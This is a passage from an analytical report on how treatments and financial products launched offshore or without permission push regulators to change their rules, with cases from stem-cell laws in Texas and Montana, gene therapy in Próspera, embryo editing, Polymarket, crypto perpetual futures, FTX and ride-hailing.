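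These harms came from many products and cannot be attributed to Celltex or to House Bill 810. Texas already had at least 71 clinics selling unapproved stem-cell treatments before the law passed. The figure of 400 is a count of published reports, and there is no record of how many people were treated, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm. The true number of cases is probably higher, because a doctor who treats an infection may never learn that the patient had been to a stem-cell clinic.

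Celltex meets the first three parts of the five-part test: a federal rule stopped the treatment, the company took it abroad, and its customers' stories reached Houston. It meets the fourth less clearly, because supporters argued from the number of Texans going abroad rather than from what had happened to them. Whether it meets the fifth depends on which rule was the target. Texas changed its law, but the FDA requirement that had closed the Texas business stayed in place.

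Treatment in Cancun may have had little influence even on the state law. Perry had wanted such a law in 2011, and Texas passed a similar one for experimental drugs in 2015. The votes were unanimous, so no single witness could have been needed for a majority. Foreign treatment gave supporters a familiar argument and one well-connected witness, but Springer's wife had not had the treatment anywhere.

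### Montana widens the right to try

A "right to try" law lets some patients take a drug that has passed phase 1 trials but does not yet have FDA approval. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage, usually in a small number of people, often healthy volunteers. Later phases test whether the drug works. Most American states have such laws, according to Duane Morris' *Montana Set to Become a "Wild West" Hub for Experimental Medical Treatments* (2025), and Congress passed a federal one in 2018.

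Montana's first right-to-try law, in 2015, covered people with terminal illnesses. In 2023 the legislature extended it to any patient who had considered the approved options. Senate Bill 535, in 2025, created a licence for clinics to sell experimental treatments. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* (2026), an article from a group that supports research on ageing, reports that the 2023 law had broad support from both parties but that the 2025 law passed narrowly.

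| | Federal Right to Try Act, 2018 | Texas House Bill 810, 2017 | Montana Senate Bill 535, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People with a life-threatening condition who have no approved option left and cannot join a trial | People with a severe chronic or terminal illness whom approved treatments are unlikely to help | Anyone who has evaluated the approved options, with a recommendation from a health care provider and informed consent |
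| Testing needed | Phase 1 complete and development continuing | A clinical trial in people under way | Phase 1 complete, plus either an FDA-approved trial under way or a documented safety record |
| Local review | None required | A board at a medical school or large hospital | A board that the treatment centre sets up or hires |

The safety requirement is the part of Montana's law that matters most for the two-step route. Until 2025, a drug had to have completed phase 1 and be in a continuing FDA-approved trial. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) kept the phase 1 requirement but allowed clinical evidence of safety from a "qualified medical institution" as an alternative to the continuing trial, and it left the state health department to define that term. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) defines it to cover institutions under any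 regulator recognised by international standards, or one with substantially equivalent standards. A company can now use a safety record from abroad to enter a market in the United States without first persuading the FDA.

Montana's rules took effect on 25 July 2026. A treatment centre pays the state $10,000 to apply for a licence and $5,000 a year to renew it, and must spend 2 per cent of its profits on treatment or insurance for Montana residents. It must also report, within five days, any adverse event that its medical director considers serious, such as a death or hospital admission.

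The review board must have at least five members, including a Montana doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who knows how to analyse clinical outcomes. No member may have a financial interest in the centre. The board approves each treatment protocol, meets at least monthly and publishes a yearly summary of safety and treatment results. The department first proposed publishing only safety figures and added treatment results in the final version. The rules do not require a comparison group, so the summary may not show whether a treatment works.

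During the consultation, members of the public asked the department to make centres label treatments as experimental in their advertising and limit their claims to the evidence the board had approved. The department declined, saying that the rules did not cover marketing. A Montana clinic can therefore market its treatments as Celltex did in its hotel ballroom, subject to general consumer law, and the yearly summary may be the only public check on its testimonials.

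Phase 1 trials also provide limited evidence of safety. MIT Technology Review's *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (2026) notes that they sometimes include as few as ten healthy people. If a drug seriously harmed one person in twenty, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of no serious harm occurring in a trial of ten people.

### How campaigners brought an offshore model to Montana

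Niklas Anzinger, an entrepreneur who runs an investment firm, wants to speed up the search for drugs that extend life. He spends most of his time in Próspera, a privately run economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, where he founded a community called Infinita City. A clinic in the zone sells experimental stem-cell and gene therapies. Anzinger told a local newspaper that he had no ties to Montana and had known it only in his imagination (article reposted by MATR as *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law*, 2026).

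Ken Bogner, the state senator behind both laws, told MIT Technology Review that he was already working on the 2023 bill when the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, a lobbying group, contacted him. The alliance then introduced him to people who helped draft the bill and testified for it. Anzinger became involved after that bill passed. He says that he and several biotechnology companies, which hoped to sell under the 2025 law, worked together to draft it. He did not name the companies.

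The alliance's founder, Dylan Livingston, argued that Americans were going abroad for these treatments anyway. In remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* (2025), he said that if they were going to have an experimental gene therapy, the money might as well stay in the country. He added that if he were a millionaire having such a therapy, he would rather be in Montana than in Honduras. Like the argument in Texas, Livingston's depends on how many people travel, not on whether the treatments help them.

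Anzinger now has a business under the law he helped to write. In July 2026 Infinita announced Montana's first review board, run by a company it controls. Developers pay $12,500 for each application, and Infinita uses the money to pay board members a flat fee. Anzinger says the board's decisions are independent. Its members include respected researchers on ageing, including Matt Kaeberlein, who has long criticised clinics that sell unproven treatments. The conflict-of-interest rule covers members' stakes in the treatment centres but does not mention the company that runs the board. That company will earn more if more developers apply, and developers are unlikely to apply to a board known for refusing them.

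The board had approved its first drug by early September 2026. The first two applications were for drugs for nerve pain and hearing loss. Anzinger was surprised by how much interest developers of cancer and brain-disease treatments showed. One applicant's drug was already in phase 2 trials in the United States, so the law's first users were not the offshore clinics whose customers had featured in the argument.

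Montana meets the test more fully than Texas does. Experimental treatment was limited in the state, clinics abroad were selling it, and people in Montana's debate knew about those clinics. Campaigners cited the flow of patients abroad to argue for change, and the legislature changed the law twice. The federal rule, again, has not changed. Goodwin's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (2026) treats Montana as a test of whether a state can take over some of the FDA's traditional role, and the FDA has not said how it will respond. When asked for an assurance that it would not penalise participating companies, it only restated the federal Right to Try Act. The head of Ceres Brain Therapeutics, a French company, is staying out because an accident in Montana might damage the company's standing with the FDA.

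Bogner's early work on the 2023 bill suggests that Montana would have loosened its law somewhat without Próspera. Anzinger's experience abroad more plausibly shaped the licensing system and the new way to qualify with a safety record, which came later, in a bill he helped draft. He also hopes for national reform and expects the states to generate evidence for it, and Montana would serve as the demonstration.

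### The case for letting patients choose

The reformers' case is strongest for people who cannot wait. Stanley Kim, whose company WinSanTor is developing a drug for nerve pain, regularly hears from people so desperate for it that some are suicidal. A drug that reaches the market in eight years may not help a patient with two years to live. Such a patient might reasonably accept a risk that a regulator deciding for everyone would refuse.

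A young woman from South Carolina flies to London every few months for a cancer treatment that an American company developed. The Alpena News' *The FDA should grant Americans the right to try new cancer treatments* (2026) reports that her doctors credit the treatment with clearing a brain tumour, and calls on the FDA to let Americans have such treatments at home. This is the domestic political pressure that follows offshore deployment. One recovery cannot show how often the treatment works, but it can give the FDA good reason to ask the London doctors for the results of all their patients.

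Reformers also argue that selling drugs before approval helps good ones survive. Tabarrok's *Montana's SB535 and a Potential Biotech Renaissance in America* (2026) argues that early revenue keeps small companies alive long enough to prove their treatments work. Kim plans to collect data from his Montana patients and continue with ordinary trials. If he does both, patients would get the drug sooner and the FDA would still get its evidence.

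Kaeberlein argues on safety grounds that Montana offers a middle ground between a ban and the unregulated clinics that a ban drives people to. For a patient who would otherwise have gone to a clinic abroad that reports to nobody, treatment in Montana, with a local doctor and serious harm reported within five days, is probably safer. The argument is weaker for people who would otherwise have stayed at home, so its strength depends on how many of Montana's patients would have travelled. Neither campaigners nor the state have measured this.

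Critics reply that the sickest patients already have another way to get experimental drugs. Under the FDA's "expanded access" programme, a doctor can request an unapproved drug for a seriously ill patient. The agency approves more than 99 per cent of requests and estimates that the form takes under 45 minutes to fill in. Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard Medical School, thinks no legitimate manufacturer should fear this process. But manufacturers can refuse to supply the drug, and many have little reason to agree because they may charge only enough to cover their costs. Montana lets them set any price, which Kaeberlein considers an advantage because it gives companies a business reason to take part.

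The same freedom lets a company profit from a drug that does not work. Historically, about one in ten drugs that enter human trials has won approval, and many of the rest failed because they were ineffective. A company that can sell after phase 1 has less reason to pay for the trials that would expose a failure, and patients who can buy a drug have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Kim plans both to sell and to run trials, but Montana's law does not require him to run them.

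### Minicircle's gene therapy in Próspera

Minicircle, an American start-up, sells a gene therapy in Próspera for about $25,000. The therapy uses small rings of DNA to deliver the gene for follistatin, a protein that counteracts a natural limit on muscle growth. Its best-known customer is Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who publishes measurements from his attempt to slow his own ageing. After the treatment, he announced that his follistatin level had risen and that a blood test showed he was ageing more slowly.

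The company has reported small average gains in lean mass, small losses of fat and lower estimates of biological age. Researchers can measure lean mass with an X-ray scan, but it includes water as well as muscle and rises when people start to exercise harder. Estimates of biological age come from chemical marks on DNA that change with age. Nobody has yet shown that lowering such an estimate with a treatment makes people live longer.

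The larger problem is that these results compare the same people before and after treatment. Someone who has paid $25,000 to build muscle and slow ageing may well train and eat differently afterwards. Johnson follows a strict diet and takes dozens of supplements, so his results cannot be attributed to any one of them. A trial that gave half the volunteers a placebo injection, without telling them which they had received, would separate the effect of the gene from the effects of training and eating differently.

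Minicircle has launched offshore, and its results are visible in the United States, largely through Johnson. Livingston and Anzinger did not rely on those results in their arguments for Montana's law, so at most the company contributed by showing that Americans would pay to go to Honduras.

### Edited babies and a rule that has not moved

Since late 2015, Congress has used a clause in the FDA's yearly budget to bar the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. A clinic cannot lawfully attempt such a pregnancy without the FDA's consent, so the clause works as a ban.

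In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company studying how to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease, had looked at countries that might allow the technique, including the United Arab Emirates. The newspaper attributed to one of the company's investors the idea of working in secret and then revealing a healthy edited child, so that the public would accept the technique before opponents could organise. Those involved denied that this was the plan, and the company has said it will not try to create a child until research shows that editing is safe.

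The idea is the purest example of the two-step route, and it would produce almost no useful evidence about safety. One healthy baby would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate of harm above 95 per cent. Some effects of a faulty edit might not appear until adulthood, or until the child had children. The public would still see a healthy baby and grateful parents.

The public did not accept a similar case in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He presented them as healthy, but scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because there were already simpler ways to protect the girls from infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

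He's experiment broke the rules in China, where he carried it out, so it fails the second part of the test there. It did count as a foreign demonstration for the United States, but it did not help those who wanted to relax the American ban. In 2019 a congressional subcommittee left the ban out of its draft budget, but the full committee restored it a few weeks later, little more than six months after news of the twins became public. The timing suggests that the scandal hurt the case for change, though many members had opposed embryo editing long before it. A future demonstration might go better than He's if the disease were untreatable and the parents well informed.

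Three-person IVF is the clearest failure of the full route from offshore deployment to domestic political pressure. It helps women with faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A federal budget clause blocks the procedure in the United States because the child inherits DNA from the donor. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced that his team had gone to Mexico to carry it out for a couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease, and that the couple now had a son. The birth made headlines worldwide, but in 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique to Americans.

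Supporters of changing the rule pointed to the technique's use abroad, above all in Britain, which had legalised it in 2015 under a licensing system. They had a sympathetic group of patients, a healthy child and a respected foreign regulator on their side. This was a stronger case than Celltex or Minicircle had, but the rule stayed in place. Emma McDonald Kennedy, summarising an investigation by the news site STAT in November 2026, describes three-person IVF as still prohibited in the United States but routinely offered in countries that do not regulate it. Clinics there also promote it to people without mitochondrial disease, and she finds no evidence for their claims.

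Part of the reason may be that Congress renews the clause each year inside a large spending bill, so its supporters only have to leave it in. The patients are also few, and those who can afford to go abroad no longer need Congress to act. Montana's campaigners had a small state legislature, a senator who already agreed with them and a law they could widen gradually, whereas Zhang's patients needed Congress to permit a change that children would inherit, soon after He Jiankui had shown the public what could go wrong.

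## Case histories from finance: crypto exchanges and prediction markets

In every medical case the federal rule survived, even where a state loosened its own. Federal financial regulators have conceded more. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a price or an event. In 2022 it forced the betting site Polymarket to stop serving Americans, and in 2025 it let the company back in. In 2026 it opened the American market to perpetual futures, which had developed on foreign crypto exchanges. The officials responsible said openly that trade had gone abroad. They had also taken office after an election in which the crypto industry spent heavily, so it is hard to tell whether the loss of trade or the political spending mattered more.

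### Polymarket leaves and returns

Polymarket's users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 per cent. The company, based in New York, opened in June 2020 and had offered more than 900 markets by January 2022. That month the CFTC (2022) announced a settlement with it. The agency found that the contracts were swaps, a type of derivative that companies can offer to the public only on a registered exchange, and Polymarket had never registered. The company paid a penalty of $1.4 million, which the agency had reduced because it cooperated, and agreed to close the markets that broke the law.

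Polymarket officially barred Americans for almost four years, but *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026) reports that they regularly found ways around the ban. Even Americans who obeyed it could see the site's odds, which news organisations often quoted alongside the polls in 2024. Users traded more than $3 billion on that year's presidential election. On the eve of the vote, Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 60 per cent chance of winning, while forecasts based on polls gave him close to 50.

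Trump's victory was only weak evidence that Polymarket forecast well, though it made the exchange look prescient. A forecaster who gave Trump a 60 per cent chance assigned the result only 1.2 times the probability assigned by one who gave him 50 per cent. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should have moved to odds of only 6 to 5 in Polymarket's favour. A good election forecast also doesn't show that an exchange protects its customers or has enough trading to work properly, which is what the CFTC's registration requirement is meant to ensure.

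Despite Polymarket's fame, FBI agents searched the Manhattan home of its founder, Shayne Coplan, eight days after the election. Under the new administration, the Justice Department and the CFTC ended their investigations of Polymarket in July 2025, about a week before the company announced that it had bought QCEX for $112 million (Fortune, 2025). QCEX consisted of an exchange, which the CFTC had licensed only on 9 July, and a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees payment. O'Boyle (2025), in *Polymarket Buys Little-Known Exchange To Gain CFTC License*, judges that Polymarket bought QCEX for its licence rather than its business.

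In early September CFTC staff gave QCEX a no-action letter, promising not to recommend enforcement over certain duties to report swaps and keep records of them. The relief was fairly routine, and Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists a similar letter to another exchange later that month. QCEX's licence barred brokers from handling customers' trades until the CFTC's *Amended Order of Designation* (2025) lifted that restriction on 24 November. Polymarket began operating in the United States again at the end of the year.

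### Compliance under a friendlier regulator

Polymarket moved abroad because event contracts of this kind must trade on a registered exchange. That rule is still in force, and Polymarket now complies by owning such an exchange. The November amendment removed a condition from a single licence, and that condition had nothing to do with Polymarket's departure. Polymarket therefore does not meet the last part of the five-part test, which requires a change in the rule or its enforcement. The closed investigations are the closest thing to a change in enforcement, but officials may drop a case because the evidence is thin or because they have lost interest.

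Kalshi, a licensed exchange in New York, got a rule on election betting overturned without going offshore. It sued the CFTC after the agency refused in 2023 to let it offer contracts on which party would control Congress. A federal judge ruled for Kalshi in September 2024, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025. By July 2026 Kalshi had about two-thirds of the combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Sweet, and investors had valued it at $22 billion. Going offshore was evidently not necessary for success in this market, and it may be why Polymarket lost its lead in the United States.

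Most of Polymarket's business was still offshore in 2026. Its American exchange handled nearly $226 million of trades in March, roughly 2 per cent of the total, while the international platform passed $10 billion, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Eyes US Return as CFTC Weighs Regulatory Fit of Offshore Platform*. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Seeks CFTC Blessing to Bring Main Exchange Back to US* (2026) reported that the company had talked to CFTC officials about lifting its ban on Americans using the main exchange. Approval would be much closer to a completed two-step route than the purchase of a licence. But in July, executives were still describing the two platforms as walled off from each other.

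By then the offshore record had become a burden. Prosecutors had charged an American soldier over bets he had placed on the international platform on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fifty new accounts there had bet heavily on a US-Iran ceasefire in the hours, and sometimes minutes, before Trump announced one. PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a reported new investigation by the CFTC, which had closed its last one a year earlier. Dan Lee, who runs the American business, complained that the size of the international platform hid his progress at home.

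Polymarket's advertising had also raised doubts about the results the public saw. *The Wall Street Journal* found evidence that influencers the company had hired showed themselves making money on fake trades. The stem-cell testimonials came from real patients, and the main worry was which patients spoke, whereas the winners in Polymarket's advertising may not have won anything.

### How perpetual futures work

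Perpetual futures are a better test of the route, because the CFTC did change its position on them. In an ordinary futures contract, two parties agree now on a price for a sale on a set date. As that date approaches, the price of the contract converges on the market price of the asset. A perpetual future has no expiry date, so exchanges keep the two prices together with a funding rate, a regular payment between traders betting that the price will rise and traders betting that it will fall.

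Suppose bitcoin costs $100,000 and the perpetual trades at $100,500. The exchange sets a funding rate of 0.05 per cent, so every eight hours a trader who has bet on a rise with a one-bitcoin contract pays about $50 to one who has bet on a fall. Other traders can collect that money at little risk by selling the perpetual and buying a bitcoin, since a gain on one roughly cancels a loss on the other. Their selling pushes the perpetual back towards $100,000. If the perpetual drops below bitcoin's price, traders betting on a fall pay those betting on a rise.

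Most of the danger comes from leverage, which means controlling a large position with a small deposit. At twenty times leverage, a customer with $5,000 can bet on $100,000 of bitcoin, and a 5 per cent fall wipes out the deposit. Some offshore exchanges have offered a hundred times leverage, where a 1 per cent fall does the same. Because the market never closes, customers can lose their whole deposit while asleep.

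The economist Robert Shiller proposed such contracts in the early 1990s, and the offshore exchange BitMEX launched the first successful version for bitcoin in 2016. According to the futures industry's trade body, FIA, monthly trading grew from $35 billion in January 2018 to $6.4 trillion in May 2025. Kalshi estimates that offshore trading rose from $28 trillion in 2023 to more than $90 trillion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). These figures count the full value of each position every time it changes hands. At twenty times leverage, a $100,000 trade adds $100,000 to the total but puts only $5,000 of the customer's money at risk.

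American law discouraged firms from offering perpetuals at home. The law firm Cahill explains that the CFTC treated them as swaps, and that any firm dealing in more than $8 billion of swaps in twelve months must register as a swap dealer. Registered dealers must hold capital and report trades, which is expensive. Since the threshold counts the full value of each trade, a firm would reach it by dealing about $22 million a day. In 2021 BitMEX agreed to a $100 million penalty after serving Americans without the required registrations. American exchanges later devised substitutes with very distant expiry dates, the first of which launched in April 2025 with a 25-year term, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

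### How perpetual futures came onshore

CFTC staff issued the first invitation to offshore exchanges on 28 August 2025, in an advisory on foreign boards of trade, the legal term for exchanges outside the United States. Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Foreign Boards of Trade Registration* (2025) explains that an exchange already regulated abroad can register with the CFTC and give American traders direct access without becoming a fully licensed American exchange. This option had existed since the 1990s and the advisory changed no rule, but it signaled to crypto companies that the agency would now welcome their applications.

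The larger change came on 29 May 2026, when the CFTC approved a bitcoin perpetual on Kalshi and, for the first time, classified such a contract as a future instead of a swap. Dealing in it therefore no longer counts towards the $8 billion threshold. On the same day, CFTC staff issued a no-action letter to Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, about its subsidiary Deribit, an offshore exchange supervised by Dubai's crypto regulator. Coinbase's brokerage can now offer ordinary American customers perpetuals that trade on Deribit itself.

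| CFTC action | What it did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on foreign exchanges, August 2025 | Invited offshore exchanges to register under existing rules | Staff guidance |
| Kalshi order, May 2026 | Allowed a bitcoin perpetual to trade as a future | A decision of the agency, which a court can overturn |
| Policy statement, May 2026 | Asked exchanges to seek approval before listing perpetuals on other types of asset | Not binding |
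| Deribit letter, May 2026 | Opened an offshore exchange's perpetuals to Americans through a broker | A staff position, which staff can withdraw |

The new classification gives customers less protection. If a broker fails because one of its futures customers cannot pay, the others may have to share the loss. Cahill notes that the rules for swaps protect customers better against this, as regulators intended. So the CFTC moved an existing product to a safer place, but also gave it lighter rules than those that had kept it out.

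The change satisfies the final part of the five-part test, although it may not last. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, sued the CFTC in June, arguing that the agency "overrode Congress's definition" of a swap, according to Law360's *CME Group Sues CFTC Over Perpetual Contracts Approval*. In October the CFTC replied that CME had not shown that the extra competition would cause it any immediate financial harm, as EconoTimes' *CFTC Challenges CME Lawsuit Over US Crypto Perpetual Futures* reports. In November the CFTC approved perpetuals on individual companies' shares, and a group backed by Cboe, another exchange operator, sued almost at once, according to Law360's *CFTC Sued As It Allows Single-Stock Perp Contracts Trading*. Both challenges come from businesses that would face new competitors, though they may still be right about the law.

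### Offshore trading as a stated reason

Officials openly cited offshore trading as one of their reasons. When the CFTC (2025) announced its August advisory, the acting chairman, Caroline Pham, said it would help to "legally onshore trading activity that was driven out of the United States". The Federal Register's *Policy Statement Concerning the Listing of Perpetual Contracts* (2026) says that most perpetual trading takes place offshore and that clear rules can stop new products from migrating to less regulated countries. Pham's successor, Michael Selig, writes in *What American Crypto Asset Perpetuals Mean For The Future Of Crypto* (2026) that perpetuals were always going to exist, and that the only question was whether they would do so under American oversight.

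These statements cover how much people traded abroad and where, but not how the customers fared. Supporters of the stem-cell laws likewise argued from the number of patients who travelled. Information about offshore outcomes was available, and some outcomes were bad. On 10 October 2025, after Trump threatened new tariffs on China, crypto prices fell so sharply that exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day, most of them perpetuals on offshore platforms. Selig's article does not mention this. The Kalshi order itself relied mainly on the size and constant activity of the ordinary bitcoin market, which make a perpetual's price harder to manipulate.

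Selig still has a serious case for bringing the trade home. An American who uses an offshore exchange through a disguised internet connection has almost no protection if the exchange fails. The CFTC can inspect a licensed exchange's books and limit leverage. But as with Montana's clinics, this protection helps only people who would otherwise have gone abroad. GARP reports that Kalshi's perpetuals passed $1 billion in trades in less than a week, but that figure does not show how many buyers had previously traded abroad.

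Pham and Selig also gave a political reason, so their statements support both explanations. Pham called the August advisory part of an effort to "deliver wins for President Trump", and Selig presented the approval as a step towards Trump's goal of making the United States the world's crypto capital.

### FTX and the failure of an offshore exchange

FTX tried much the same strategy four years before Polymarket. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the exchange in 2019 and moved its headquarters to the Bahamas in 2021. Its main platform offered perpetual futures to customers outside the United States. In October 2021 its American affiliate bought LedgerX, a small exchange and clearing house with a CFTC licence, and soon asked the agency to amend that licence. FTX wanted to take leveraged trades from ordinary customers without brokers, and to have software close losing positions at any hour. It could point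 to its own offshore exchange, which already worked this way. Bankman-Fried also promoted a Senate bill that would have given the CFTC authority over much of the crypto market, and was one of the largest donors in the 2022 midterm elections.

In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. About $8 billion was missing because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use customers' deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and withdrew its application to the CFTC. The Senate bill expired when that Congress ended. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

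Until that week FTX had looked successful. Investors had valued it at $32 billion, its customers traded smoothly, and its name was on a basketball arena in Miami. None of this could have revealed that the deposits were gone, because an exchange that has lost its deposits can still pay withdrawals normally as long as only a few customers ask at once. An audit might have revealed the loss, but the American regulator had no power to order one in the Bahamas.

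LedgerX, by contrast, stayed solvent. Its licence required it to keep customers' money separate from its own, and Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, cited this when he asked Congress for more authority. One company is a small sample, but the comparison is unusually close because the two businesses had the same owner and one survived the month in which the other failed. It supports bringing offshore trade under existing safeguards, but doesn't support relaxing those safeguards in the process.

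FTX's collapse set back the industry's supporters in Washington and strengthened its opponents. In 2023 the CFTC sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and bonds, sued both Binance and Coinbase. FTX's collapse cannot explain all of the enforcement, since the penalties against BitMEX and Polymarket came before it, as did several other crypto failures in 2022.

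FTX's collapse affected Congress only briefly. In May 2024, eighteen months after the bankruptcy, the House of Representatives voted 279 to 136, with 71 Democrats in favor, to give crypto companies clearer and mostly lighter rules. Regulators continued to resist lighter rules until Trump took office in January 2025, a little over two years after FTX failed. By then the bankruptcy managers had recovered enough to promise most customers the full dollar value their accounts had on the day of the filing, which may have made the scandal easier to forget.

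### Fairshake's money and the laws that followed

Fairshake is a super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz provided most of its money. Fairshake and two affiliated funds raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections and spent more than $130 million on races for Congress. AI investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, have since set up a similar fund called Leading the Future.

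Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the committee responsible for banking law and was sceptical of crypto. It spent another $10 million attacking Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California. The advertisements seldom mentioned crypto. Fairshake was therefore showing politicians how much opposition might hurt them, which is the C in the condition H > L + C, rather than trying to persuade voters that the industry's record, offshore or anywhere else, justified a change in the law.

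Brown lost by less than four percentage points in a state Trump won by eleven, so he might have lost without Fairshake. More than fifty of the candidates it supported won, but many were in safe seats. A legislator deciding how to vote in 2025 could not know how much the money had mattered, but had good reason not to risk having it spent against them.

Congress acted quickly. In April 2025 Trump signed its resolution cancelling a rule that would have made some crypto trading services report their customers' sales to the tax authorities. In July the GENIUS Act became law, after passing the Senate 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122. It requires issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, to hold a dollar of safe assets for each one. The act gave the industry the legal recognition it wanted, but also imposed a federal safety rule where there had been none. A broader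 bill, the CLARITY Act, passed the House in the same week. It had not become law when the CFTC approved perpetuals, and Unchained describes the agency as using letters and guidance in the meantime.

### Whether the election or the offshore trade changed the rules

The timing suggests that the 2024 election, more than the growth of offshore trading, led the CFTC to reconsider perpetuals. Offshore trading in perpetuals grew enormously between 2018 and 2024, and throughout that time the CFTC penalised exchanges that let Americans in. The agency asked for public comments on allowing perpetuals in April 2025, three months after Trump took office, and a White House working group recommended wider access in July. If volume alone had moved the agency, it should have begun to soften earlier.

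Regulators also became more lenient toward companies that had not moved offshore. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, and the CFTC dropped its appeal against Kalshi in May. Personnel seem to have been decisive. The CFTC has five seats, but Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update* (2025) noted just after the August advisory that Pham would soon be the only commissioner. Selig later cast the only vote on the policy statement, so a president who wanted a different policy had to replace only one person.

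Campaign money is harder to connect to these decisions. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, and the laws Congress passed in 2025 did not deal with perpetuals or prediction markets. Other crypto donors supported Trump, who in July 2024 had promised the industry a friendlier government. Trump's family also has crypto businesses, and Sweet reports that Donald Trump Jr. has invested in Polymarket through his venture capital firm. Money and family interests could have influenced the regulators through the president, but the public record does not show how much. Fairshake more plausibly influenced Congress, where dozens of Democrats voted for the industry's bills.

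Offshore trading probably affected which products the new officials chose to approve. Foreign exchanges had spent almost a decade refining perpetuals and building demand for them, so Selig could present approval as catching up with an existing market. Polymarket's years abroad gave it the money to buy a licence and made it famous, but Kalshi's lawsuit did more to change the law.

Under a less friendly commission, staff could withdraw the Deribit letter without a vote, and a new majority could try to classify perpetuals as swaps again. But by then many Americans may have open positions and several domestic exchanges may depend on the fees, which would make perpetuals much harder to remove.

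## Ride-hailing: what comparisons across many places show

Uber, whose app connects passengers with drivers who use their own cars, built up its customers mostly in the places whose taxi rules it wanted changed, while Polymarket and the crypto exchanges built up theirs abroad. Ride-hailing is therefore a poor test of the first step of the two-step route, the offshore launch, but a better test of the second, domestic political pressure. Uber turned satisfied users into political pressure in so many places that researchers can compare dozens of cities and nearly every American state. These include places where the pressure failed, which tend to be missing from the case histories.

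### Going over the cities' heads

Uber and its smaller rival Lyft usually entered a city without asking permission, and attracted drivers and passengers with subsidies and referral bonuses. They argued that taxi rules did not apply to them because they were technology companies, but many cities disagreed. Regulators ordered Uber to stop operating in San Francisco as early as 2010, according to the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank. Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), in *By the People and for the People*, count 130 local bans in 64 American cities between 2009 and 2019.

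The companies responded by appealing to state governments. According to Mobility Lab, California's utilities commission created a legal category for ride-hailing in 2013 and took charge of regulating it, which removed Uber from the control of San Francisco's transport agency. In 2014 Colorado became the first state to pass a law that authorised the service and barred cities and counties from adding their own rules. By 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. It also sent users in-app messages linking to a petition to their legislators. By 2019, 49 states had legalised ride-hailing.

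### How long each state took

Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, asked why some states legalised ride-hailing sooner than others. For each state, they recorded the time between the first local launch, which was often illegal, and a state law permitting the service. They expected this time to be shorter in states with more "regulatory freedom", meaning those that already regulated business more lightly. The expectation comes from public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and interest groups pursue their own interests as people do in markets.

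Averaging how long states took to pass a law would make them look faster than they were, because the average would leave out states that still had no law when the data ended. Survival analysis avoids this by estimating, for each period, what share of the states still without a law passes one.

Suppose 40 states have no ride-hailing law at the start of a year, 20 that regulate business lightly and 20 that regulate it heavily. If ten of the lightly regulated states and five of the heavily regulated ones legalise ride-hailing during the year, the rates are 50 and 25 per cent, so the lightly regulated states are legalising twice as fast. The next year's calculation covers only the 25 states that still have no law. A state that never legalises counts in every year until the data end.

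Deerfield and Elert found that states with greater regulatory freedom passed laws legalising ride-hailing sooner. If the same holds for other products, the first governments to relax their rules will tend to be those least committed to them, and early victories will be of little help in predicting how a stricter government will respond.

The design cannot show that regulatory freedom caused the difference. States' regulatory habits are not random, and the Republican National Committee was campaigning for Uber in 2014, so party loyalty could explain some of the pattern. Statistical controls remove only the influences that researchers measure. The states also did not decide independently. Many worked from the same model bill, and in March 2015 the ride-hailing companies and car insurers agreed on a standard insurance package, which removed a large obstacle everywhere at once.

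A study of how long states took to legalise ride-hailing also counts a permissive law and a demanding one as the same event. Because almost every state legalised it in the end, such a study can explain how fast the rules changed much better than whether they would change.

### What the petitions achieved

Wen and colleagues studied both the content and the timing of states' ride-hailing laws from 2012 to 2019, and noted the years in which the companies asked users to petition a state government. In a given year, a state with a petition was more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing as a similar state without one.

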